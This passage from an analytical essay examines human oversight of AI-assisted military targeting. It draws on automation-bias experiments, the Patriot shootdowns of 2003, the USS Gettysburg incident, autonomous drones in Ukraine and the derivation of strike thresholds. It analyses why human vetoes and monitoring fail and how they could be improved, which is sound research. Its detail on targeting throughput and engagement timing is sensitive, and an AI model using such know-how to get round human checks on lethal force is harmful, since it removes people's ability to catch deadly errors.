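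The result on explanations is similarly ambiguous. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show users part of the basis for a recommendation, reduced aversion and promoted more thoughtful evaluation. Perhaps the soldiers approved more strikes because they could see that the recommendations were sound, but a detailed file can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive. To show that explanations improve review, an experimenter would have to plant wrong recommendations and find that people approved more of the right ones without approving more of the wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

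Other soldiers have expressed the same distrust in words. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants received advice from either a robot or a human. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as fewer deaths. They may have thought for themselves, or the advice may have swayed them without their noticing. An experimenter can tell which by recording what people decide before they hear the advice.

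### People who change their minds

In the first experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played the part of a drone operator. They saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times.

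The robot disagreed with half of the participants' answers, chosen at random. They nevertheless changed their identification in 58.3 percent of the cases where it disagreed. Their first answers had been right 72.1 percent of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy was 53.8 percent, little better than chance. The researchers had reminded them that, in the scenario, errors could kill children, and the robot had told them that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs.

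The conditions of the experiment partly excuse this poor result for human review. The symbol had disappeared, so participants couldn't check their memory, and nobody told them how earlier trials had turned out. On average they rated their confidence in their first answer at 55 out of 100. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started at 66, and those who changed it had started at 49. An unsure person has reason to move towards the view of an adviser they believe is competent. Participants who had first seen an ally also reversed less often than those who had first seen an enemy, so they were harder to talk into killing than out of it. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend to model real target identification, but a careless army could easily put reviewers in the same position, with no independent evidence and no knowledge of the machine's error rate.

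In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to study who relies too much on a machine. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge tended to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could leave them more prone to over-rely on it than no course at all. However, the public sample contained few experts, as only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

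In May 2025, Kahn and Horowitz worked with Laura Resnick Samotin to run the same task with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had been to university. Participants saw a partly obscured picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After answering, they usually received a recommendation that the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer.

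On the easier trials, where the picture still contained enough to show whether the advice was right, Kahn and colleagues found that cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, against 9.0 percent for the public. In a statistical model restricted to trials where the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. The researchers suggest that cadets switched to bad advice about half as often because of their military education and exposure to AI, though they say they can't prove this. During practice, the cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, which is close to guessing between two answers. The model adjusts for practice scores, but the two groups also took the survey three years apart, and the cadets were volunteers earning a small course bonus.

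The cadets responded more than the public did to how the researchers described the adviser's testing. They switched nearly twice as often when told it was extensively trained and tested as when told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had made both advisers wrong equally often, so the cadets were responding to the description rather than to any difference in accuracy, as an officer might respond to a manufacturer's claims.

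Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. These rejection rates are probably much too high, because the researchers counted advice as followed only if a person switched to it. About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, or half, should have involved correct advice, yet the paper counts 229 rejections of it. The cadets identified most aircraft correctly, so they can't have disagreed with correct advice that often. The count must include many cadets whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to switch. The 8.3 percent probably understates how often wrong advice overturned a right answer, because in some trials with wrong advice the cadet was wrong from the start.

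Some reviewers may ignore the software. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 12 short video clips to each of 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The trainees controlled a simulated remote gun that protected a patrol, and were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried simulated AI labels, some of which were false. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly.

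The trainees had plenty of room for improvement. In the clips where a stranger walked out of a cabin, they were much less likely to decide correctly if the stranger held a camera rather than a rifle. The right decision with a camera was to hold fire, so trainees must often have shot someone who posed no threat. Correct labels did not detectably prevent these errors. The researchers had warned everyone that labels might be wrong, which may have led trainees to disregard them all. The study also had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

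### Why the results differ

The studies contradict each other less than their headline findings suggest, because the experimenters measured different things. *Black Box Warfare* compared approvals for two sources of information, Holbrook and Kahn counted changes of mind, and Dobos scored final decisions. The same soldier could trust software less than a colleague, change his mind when the software contradicts him, and still miss his own errors.

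Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the evidence reviewers could see for themselves. The Australian trainees relied on the video in front of them, while the people in Holbrook's experiment had only a fading memory, and the less they trusted it, the more readily they deferred to the machine. This would also explain why the first condition for real approval matters so much, since even a conscientious reviewer has little basis for challenging the machine's assessment without independent evidence.

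Higher stakes seem to make people more suspicious of machines. Shereshevsky cites earlier research that found this, and his own participants were most reluctant to rely on the AI when they expected the most civilian harm. But high stakes alone aren't enough to make people resist the machine, because Holbrook's participants were also simulating a decision to kill and mostly gave way. The stakes in all of these experiments were imaginary. Dobos and colleagues use Mary Cummings's term "moral buffering" for people leaning on a machine to spare themselves guilt if things go badly. Survey participants have little guilt to avoid, so experiments may underestimate how much people would rely on the machine when the killing is real. Real stakes could equally make people refuse everything, and no ethical experiment could settle the question.

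Two kinds of expertise also matter. Knowing about AI may help people judge when to distrust it, as the nine-country study suggests, and being good at the task gives them a first answer worth defending. The West Point comparison can't fully separate the two, since the cadets both knew more about AI and were better at the task than the public.

Horowitz and Kahn regard it as well established from research outside the military that tight deadlines increase over-reliance. Holbrook's participants over-relied even without a deadline, when they could look at the returning image for as long as they liked. None of these experiments gave people 20 seconds for some nominations and ten minutes for others, so they don't show what a commander would gain from the longer review.

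The studies also presented advice in different ways. Holbrook's robot contradicted participants aloud and then asked them to answer again, while the Australian labels appeared on the screen without any prompt to reconsider. Participants gave way to the robot as often when it was projected as when it was physically present, but those who thought it more intelligent gave way more. A polished interface that made software look intelligent could have a similar effect.

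### Why distrust is no safeguard

Someone who favours mandatory approval might find algorithm aversion reassuring. If soldiers are going to err, it seems better that they refuse too many nominations than approve too many, because a refusal does not directly kill anyone.

General distrust of the machine doesn't help a reviewer find its mistakes. If suspicious reviewers reject half of the wrong nominations and 40 percent of the right ones in the earlier example of 1,000, they approve 50 wrong strikes and 540 right ones. That is fewer wrong strikes than the more trusting reviewers approved, but the share of approved strikes that are wrong rises from 7.6 to 8.5 percent, and 360 real targets escape. Commanders who lose that many targets will look for ways around the reviewers.

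Aversion does not always favour restraint either, because software can also label something harmless. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with a wrong judgment of their own. The human approval required for the attack was itself the error. The Australian trainee who shot a person holding a camera, despite a correct label, made a similar mistake on a small scale.

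Automation bias lowers c, the share of wrong nominations that reviewers catch, and algorithm aversion raises f, the share of correct nominations that they reject. Both biases narrow the gap between c and f, and review improves accuracy only through that gap. The experiments don't provide a reliable estimate of the gap in a real targeting cell, but they show that it can be close to zero when reviewers lack their own evidence. Human approval alone is therefore not a reason to assume that the gap is large.

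### Designs that might help

A common suggestion is that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's. Holbrook's participants and the West Point cadets both did this. Holbrook's participants mostly abandoned their first answers when challenged, so recording a judgment doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will stick to it. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so the results can't show whether the order helped.

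The system could also use the record to identify cases where the reviewer's first answer differs from the software's, and send them to someone who has seen neither answer instead of inviting the reviewer to reconsider. Holbrook's participants were right 72.1 percent of the time before the robot spoke, and this procedure would have preserved those answers.

Judging a picture before knowing the software's assessment is difficult in practice, because a reviewer who receives only the pictures the software nominated already knows that assessment. To judge independently, she would need a queue that also included vehicles the software had passed over, without labels showing which were which. She would then see some of the threats the software missed, but she would have far more pictures to review.

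A related idea is to insert known false targets among the real nominations. A commander could then measure how many wrong nominations the reviewers catch, which ordinary operations rarely reveal in time. If reviewers caught 30 out of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate would probably lie between 21 and 39 percent. Planting errors might also keep reviewers more alert, because they would meet errors more often. The evidence for this is indirect. Lyell and Coiera found that people rely too much on constantly accurate aids, but none of the experiments above tested planted targets. Engineers would need to ensure that a planted target could never reach a weapon. The test would also measure only the kinds of error that somebody had thought to plant, which might not include nominating a truck full of irrigation pipe.

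Changes to the screen have somewhat better support. Kahn and colleagues cite research on automation bias concluding that the most effective designs prompt people to think critically about an output and verify it independently. For the truck, the screen might show the drone video before the score, and present the footage of farmworkers loading pipe alongside the evidence for a launcher. *Black Box Warfare* also offers evidence that the information soldiers see about a recommendation changes how they treat it.

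Warnings need more care, because a general statement about reliability seems to raise or lower people's trust in every case. The Australian trainees heard that labels could be wrong and then made no detectable use of correct ones, while the West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser simply because it was described as well tested. Telling reviewers where the software fails, for example that it confuses half-hidden farm machinery with launchers, would be more useful because they could check those nominations more closely. This is a plausible inference from the experiments, though none of them tested it.

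### Whether approval slows the killing

Most of these designs take time, and supporters of mandatory approval count that in the rule's favour. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported from a hearing in Washington where critics feared that software was working faster than people could check it. Requiring every strike to wait for human approval seems to prevent this by definition.

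How much approving each strike slows an army depends on how long each review takes and how many reviewers there are. The American military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran, according to a Washington Post report that an essay from Georgia Tech (2026) quotes. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but the time spent reviewing each target can't be inferred from the rate, because staffs prepare many targets days before a campaign starts. Seven reviewers at a time, working around the clock, could have given each target ten minutes. In eight-hour shifts, this would take 21 people, which a large military can easily find.

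The rule would put a tighter limit on the US Army's ambition of a thousand decisions an hour. If each review took ten minutes, a cell of 20 people could make only 120 decisions an hour. But if the rule required only approval, with no minimum time, the army could comply and still make a thousand by giving each decision 72 seconds or by hiring more reviewers. To slow killing reliably, the rule would have to set a minimum time for each review and limit the number of reviewers.

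Shereshevsky suggests that a traditional process might find a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate fifty a day. One diligent officer who spent ten minutes on each could review all fifty in a little over eight hours. A human would have examined every target, and the army would still have more than 180 times as many to attack over the year.

Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany argue that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and process more targets. Software removes the last limit, and a reviewer whose job is to catch errors doesn't restore it, because even a perfect reviewer would refuse every wrong nomination and approve every right one, however many there were.

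One remedy the two lawyers explore is to restrict which strikes an army may carry out with such software. One restriction would make a software-assisted strike presumptively unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, and another would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Either would restrain an army even if its reviewers were quick and numerous. Shereshevsky says this part of his work is theory, not measurement. He also leaves open whether, in a city war between bitter enemies, armies without the software would destroy much less or would attack as widely as their staffs could manage.

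## Supervising a system that acts unless stopped

Air defence crews ran short of time to check targets decades before targeting cells did. A cell with too many nominations can delay some or bring in more reviewers, but a crew under missile attack can do neither. Engineers therefore built air defences that can fire automatically unless a person on the loop stops them.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has known the system since the late 1970s, regards supervising it as a different kind of job from operating it.

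### What the supervisor sees and can do

A Patriot crew works in a van and sees airborne objects only on a radar display. The computer classifies each object by its flight profile and by its response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The display then shows a symbol for an aircraft or a type of missile.

A supervisor who has only the symbol on her display has no reason to intervene. She needs conflicting information, such as a schedule that has friendly jets returning at that hour, a voice on the radio, or a track that turns when a missile would fly straight. She can then halt the engagement before launch or abort the interceptor in flight. She can also take the whole battery out of automatic mode or take its launchers off ready status. If she has done none of this because she is still thinking, the system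 launches the interceptor.

Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is nearly all or nothing. It gives operators few chances to influence the computer's reasoning during an engagement.

### Why speed led to automatic modes

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and a commander facing nuclear warheads will accept a high risk of error. Patriot operates lower, in crowded airspace, so when the army fielded it in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. According to Hawley, engaging them was too complex and fast for a person to take part in each step.

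Warships with Aegis face the same problem, and Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, is there for whatever gets past their missiles.

A supervisor can have only seconds to assess each incoming missile. In an illustrative case, a missile flying at 300 metres a second and detected at 15 kilometres arrives in 50 seconds. If classification takes 10 seconds, the supervisor has 40 left, or 5 for each missile if eight arrive together. The time per track is (d/v − c)/n, where d is the detection distance, v the speed, c the classification time and n the number of tracks. For eight missiles at 900 metres a second, this is less than one second each. The real times would be shorter still, because the interceptor also needs time to fly out. A gun that opens fire at 1.5 kilometres would have 5 seconds in total to stop the slower missile.

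The default matters most for the tracks she never reaches. Suppose a proper check takes 10 seconds, so she can check four of the eight, and suppose that seven are missiles and one is a friendly jet with a broken transponder. If every shot needs her approval, three or four missiles get through because she has no time to approve shots at them. If the system fires unless she objects, no missile gets through for lack of approval, but there is an even chance that it shoots down the jet. With seven friendly jets and one missile, a system that fires unless she objects would shoot down three or four jets. Firing by default therefore makes sense when nearly everything the system marks as hostile is hostile, or when a missed missile would do far more harm than a wrong shot.

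### Watching and taking over

The calculation assumes that the supervisor is alert and knows what is going on when the missiles appear. A Patriot general described the difficulty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it unrealistic to expect anyone to stay highly vigilant over a machine that is nearly always right. Crews also learn to skip checks after long stretches without trouble.

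Attention is only part of the problem. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task and automated it to different degrees with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. When the program failed, people who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to the shift from actively solving a problem to passively watching a machine solve it. People who kept more control stayed more aware of the situation.

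If the supervisor in the example needs 20 seconds to work out what is happening, she has 20 left for eight tracks, or two and a half seconds each. More drills may not help much. Hawley points out that operators must know the system deeply to correct it, yet routine supervision gives them little practice in the rare situations that require correction. Pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls lose skill in a similar way.

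### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The inquiries found faults in the machines, the operators' actions and the army's training.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew queried the track's IFF, got no answer and launched in self-defence, killing both airmen.

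The computer made the error because its classification criteria were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. Engineers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, but the investigators thought they should have reflected the missiles Iraq actually had. The Tornado's IFF had also failed, probably because of a power fault that gave the crew no warning. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it.

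The Patriot crew followed its rules of engagement, but the investigators believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They said the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may count from different moments, but the crew would deserve much more blame if it had a minute than if it had less than 10 seconds.

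The army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system rather than wait, and they practised on generic threats more than on false alarms. This crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the traffic overhead. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports a simpler account from American officials, who said the failed transponder led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft.

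By the British account, a person launched this missile, so the Tornado shootdown is a case of poor approval as much as poor supervision. The second shootdown is a clearer test of the veto. Commanders wanted an additional check before any further engagement, so they had units put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant only to prepare. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile. The pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

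In this case the machine mistakenly displayed a false track, and the operator gave an order whose effect he did not foresee. The design made his error easy because a command that sounded like preparation gave the system permission to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not terminating the engagement after launch, when, in the board's view, he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew it had engaged an F/A-18, and a supervisor can't be expected to veto a mistake he doesn't know is happening. A December 2004 Washington Post article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reported that US Central Command's investigation traced the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre.

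The army criticized its training more harshly than it criticized individuals. Hawley quotes its investigators as objecting to "rote drills" and concluding that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Operational tests had already shown that the system misclassified tracks, but this information never reached operator training. In a July 2003 briefing, covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army added that officers had become worse at following other air traffic because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years.

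The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight clear successes and one probable, and none caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the two wrong engagements amounted to roughly one for every 20,000 friendly flights, but they made up 18 percent of Patriot's 11 engagements. The Board attributed these errors to the army's use of a largely automatic protocol, designed for heavy missile attacks, in a sky where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. It recommended giving operators more control.

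Taking the decision away from the batteries also had a drawback. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force allowed it to engage only with the Air Force's specific authorisation. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone could obtain permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them.

### A veto over other people

Vetoes can also be slow when a system is not in an automatic mode. On the night of 21 December 2024, people aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg ordered two missiles fired at American F/A-18s in the Red Sea. One hit a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the ship's screens showed the jets as "unknown", and the team in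 its combat information centre took them for cruise missiles.

A military lawyer with the carrier group noticed friendly markings on the tracks, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Even so, the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold or cease fire for almost five minutes (Air Force Times, *Five minutes of chaos*, 2025). The team had expected its IFF and data link to work, although both had been failing for weeks. The navy's investigators called the decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Washington Examiner, *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*) and thought that people at several levels could have prevented it.

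The captain had a clear reason and the authority to intervene, but still took longer than any missile would have allowed. Janes reported a statement in which the navy blamed, among other things, a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser. A junior officer who has to contradict a commander during an attack may hesitate even when the evidence is good. If a computer replaced the commander, the officer would no longer have to contradict a superior but would still have to decide amid the confusion of the attack.

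### Stopping one shot or stopping the system

The supervisor could watch for faults in the system as a whole, such as a drift in what it marks as hostile, instead of trying to catch individual wrong engagements. If she found a fault, she could switch the system off or narrow its limits.

The operator has seconds to judge a single shot, and she usually sees less data than the computer has already used. She does better than the computer only if she has information it lacks, such as that a damaged jet is coming home without a transponder. She may have hours to detect a fault in the whole system, and she can check every classification, not just the few that end in a launch. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 friendly aircraft fly each day and the computer normally marks 20 of them as hostile for a moment before correcting itself. Chance alone would almost never take that count above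 35. If it reaches 40 one afternoon, she can tell that something has changed before anyone has been shot at.

Software can do this counting better than a person and raise the alarm. A person is better at finding out why the count rose, because the cause could be a software update, a new flight route or an enemy trick, and each calls for a different response. People therefore seem better suited to supervising a system over hours than to vetoing individual shots, provided somebody collects the near misses and passes them to the supervisor.

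The army's record suggests that nobody had the job of watching the system for patterns of error before 2003. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991, and operational tests had revealed the same weakness, but neither led to an adequate fix. Even if done well, such monitoring can't save the people hit before a pattern appears, and a sudden false track like the one that led to White's death may leave no pattern.

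### When the link fails

All these interventions depend on a connection between the supervisor and the weapon. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links that carry video back from drones and commands out to them. Engineers must choose what a drone does when the link drops. It can turn back or crash harmlessly, which lets any enemy with a jammer defeat it, or it can carry on without a supervisor able to stop it.

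Both sides have mostly chosen to let their systems carry on, but only late in the attack. Until recently, armies used machine vision at scale only in the final stage, after an operator had picked the target, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that Ukrainian systems can track targets and steer themselves over the last stretch but typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves.

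This time, a small drone attacks the truck from the first section. The pilot sees the truck on video and locks on at 400 metres, and then jamming cuts the link. At 20 metres a second, the drone flies unsupervised for 20 seconds. The pilot was in the loop for choosing the truck, but if a child comes out of the barn during those 20 seconds, the pilot can't see the child or steer away.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that when a drone is jammed, only what people did before launch still counts, and human control becomes an illusion. This is true of a drone sent to look for targets by itself, but it is too strong when a pilot has just locked on to a particular truck, because the pilot's judgment is then at most 20 seconds old.

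### The reported killings near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia

In June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had tested such a drone on Russian soldiers about two years earlier. Its source was Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone company Aero Center, who spoke at a press event arranged by a Ukrainian embassy. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian news report, describes the test. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to destroy whatever their software recognised. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones flew over afterwards and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

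If this happened as described, humans were out of the loop. People had chosen the area and the kinds of target, but nobody chose which soldiers to attack or could call off an attack on any of them.

The evidence is thin, however. A named industry figure made the claim in public, but nobody independent has confirmed the deaths or how they happened. According to Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, an article for the Swiss news site Watson, Kokhanovskyy was not there, no video exists, and the Ukrainian military did not comment. In August, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still included the qualifier "if confirmed". The piloted drones are the only check anyone has described, and they belonged to the side that ran the test. They could show that soldiers were dead, but on a heavily contested front they could not easily show which weapon had killed them or whether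 software had selected them.

Kokhanovskyy said that the technology had not spread, because Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. He added that officials were discussing a looser rule with companies. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone regiment had no part in the test, said his unit always keeps an operator in control.

The physical evidence is better for a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage attribute the deaths to an experimental drone that aimed itself, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Times reporters saw two drones of this kind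 from the same attack and photographed the Nvidia computer module in each. But Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians does not appear in the article. The reporters' evidence therefore supports the claim that Russia used such drones that day, but the claim that one of them killed the civilians rests on Ukrainian investigators.

The attack also does not clearly show that software selected people as targets. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the operators had programmed the drone to hit propane tanks at the station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. It may just have flown badly. A supervisor with a working link might have steered it away, or might have wanted it to hit the tanks.

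### Is a veto worth having?

The best argument for supervision is that requiring approval can get people killed. An essay in The Cipher Brief makes this argument using Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without approval for each interception. When many drones attack at once, those still queued for an operator's approval reach their targets. The possible errors also differ from those in the example of the launcher in the valley. An interceptor that wrongly hits an unmanned drone destroys only a machine, although a friendly crew may also be in the sky, as the Tornado's was.

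The second argument is scale. Ukraine's Avengers software identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week for people to validate, or about one every 50 seconds, day and night. One supervisor could watch over many more drones than one pilot could fly, and Ukraine is short of soldiers. Its front-line units are at 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength.

Supervision might also expose fewer operators to attack. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week. Such losses are a strong reason to move operators away from the front, but Ukraine is working on letting pilots fly drones from anywhere in the country, which would protect them while keeping them in control of each attack. Autonomy has an advantage over remote piloting only where jamming makes remote control impossible, and there the supervisor also loses her link to the drone.

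Critics reply that a veto nobody can use in time amounts to no human role. Hawley has watched officials declare Patriot under "positive human control" when this meant little more than that someone was sitting at the console, and he considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice. The critics are right about individual shots, because a supervisor with two and a half seconds per track does not decide which tracks the system engages, and calling her "on the loop" conceals that. She still helps decide when to switch the automatic mode on and off, and what area it covers. Against a salvo of missiles at sea, with no friendly aircraft nearby, that may be all the human judgment the situation allows, and a captain who insisted on more could lose the ship.

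An army can measure whether its crews are able to use a veto. It can put them in a simulator, mix in friendly aircraft with dead transponders, and count how many they save. The US Army came close to doing this in 2006, when it tested new Patriot software meant to fix the problems of 2003. By Hawley's account, the crews' training had not met its objectives, and friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still far too frequent. With crews in that position, whether a returning friendly jet is shot down depends largely on how broadly someone wrote the classification criteria before the war.

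## Putting human judgment into training, design and planning

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had at most a minute to think, while the engineers who set the computer's criteria for classifying an anti-radiation missile had far longer. The British investigators thought those criteria were too broad. Some writers conclude that people should make their most important judgments at that earlier stage, while they still have time to argue, consult lawyers and run tests.

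For the launcher classifier, people decide what counts as a target, which images to collect, who labels them and by what rule, and how much worse one kind of error is than the other. They set the threshold, run the tests, limit where and for how long the system may operate, and later decide what it should learn from operators' corrections. A military expert or a lawyer could change something important at each of these points, but she would do so without knowing about the truck beside the barn.

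### What counts as a target

A weapon that picks its own targets needs a description of a target that a machine can check. Richard Moyes calls this a "target profile" in a 2019 paper for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. The profile is the set of conditions under which the system applies force. For an anti-personnel mine, it might simply be a weight of more than 10 kilograms pressing down, and for an anti-vehicle mine, more than 150. Some torpedoes use sounds, and some missile defences use radar signatures.

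The profile never exactly matches the things its designers want to hit. A weight of more than 10 kilograms, for example, fits a child as well as a soldier. If designers narrow the profile, the weapon may fail to strike real targets whose sensor readings don't quite fit. If they keep it crude, Moyes points out, commanders may need stricter controls on where they use the weapon. His example is a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. A commander who uses it against armoured vehicles has to know that civilian cars also fit the profile.

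A lawyer can reject a profile at this stage, for instance one that relies on engine heat alone near a village road. An officer who has hunted launchers could insist on a separate category for trucks carrying irrigation pipe. But neither can add a fact to the profile that the sensor doesn't measure. A satellite image doesn't show whether the crew wants to surrender, or whether the enemy abandoned the launcher last week.

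### Data and labels

The officer can also ask the developers for better images, such as launchers under tarpaulins, burnt-out wrecks, and the makes of harvester that local farmers drive. She can't supply images of a decoy that the enemy hasn't built yet.

Then someone has to label the images. Suppose two of three annotators label a covered truck a launcher and the third labels it a pipe carrier. If the developers keep only the majority label, the network learns from an image marked "launcher", with no record of the disagreement. An expert couldn't tell from the image what was under the tarpaulin, but she could write a rule that labels such images "unclear" or sends split votes to someone with other evidence, such as footage of what the truck did next.

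Labelling gets harder when the category is legal or political. An annotator cannot tell from a photograph or a phone record whether a civil defence worker belongs to an armed group. Similar questions have come up about the data behind Israel's Lavender system. A lawyer can help a lot by writing a strict definition, but approving a loose one can do lasting harm because the classifier will apply it to everyone it assesses.

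### Deriving the threshold

The choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that the truck is a launcher, F the harm of striking a harmless truck (a false positive), and M the harm of leaving a real launcher alone (a missed threat). If the army strikes, the expected harm is (1 − p)F, because the strike is a mistake only if the truck is harmless. If it holds fire, the expected harm is pM. Striking does less expected harm when

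(1 − p)F < pM,

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

If the army considers a wrong strike nine times as bad as a missed launcher, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. If it considers a wrong strike four times as bad, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. If the truck scores 0.85, an army that uses the nine-to-one ratio holds fire, while an army that uses four to one strikes, even though both have the same software and the same picture. Counting a missed launcher as one unit of harm, the expected harm from holding fire is 0.85 in both cases, while the expected harm from striking is 1.35 at nine to one (0.15 × 9) and 0.6 at four to one (0.15 × 4).

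There is good reason to involve officers and lawyers in deciding how bad it is to kill a farmer by mistake relative to missing a launcher, because nothing in the training images determines that ratio. If nobody with authority chooses it, a programmer may choose it without noticing, for example by setting a threshold of 0.5, which counts the two errors as equally bad.

The rule assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that about 85 percent of vehicles with a score of 0.85 are launchers. The invented classifier in the valley was far from calibrated. It gave 39 vehicles a score of at least 0.8, but only nine were launchers. If a mistaken strike does four times the harm of a missed launcher, striking all 39 would do 120 units of harm (30 × 4) to prevent nine.

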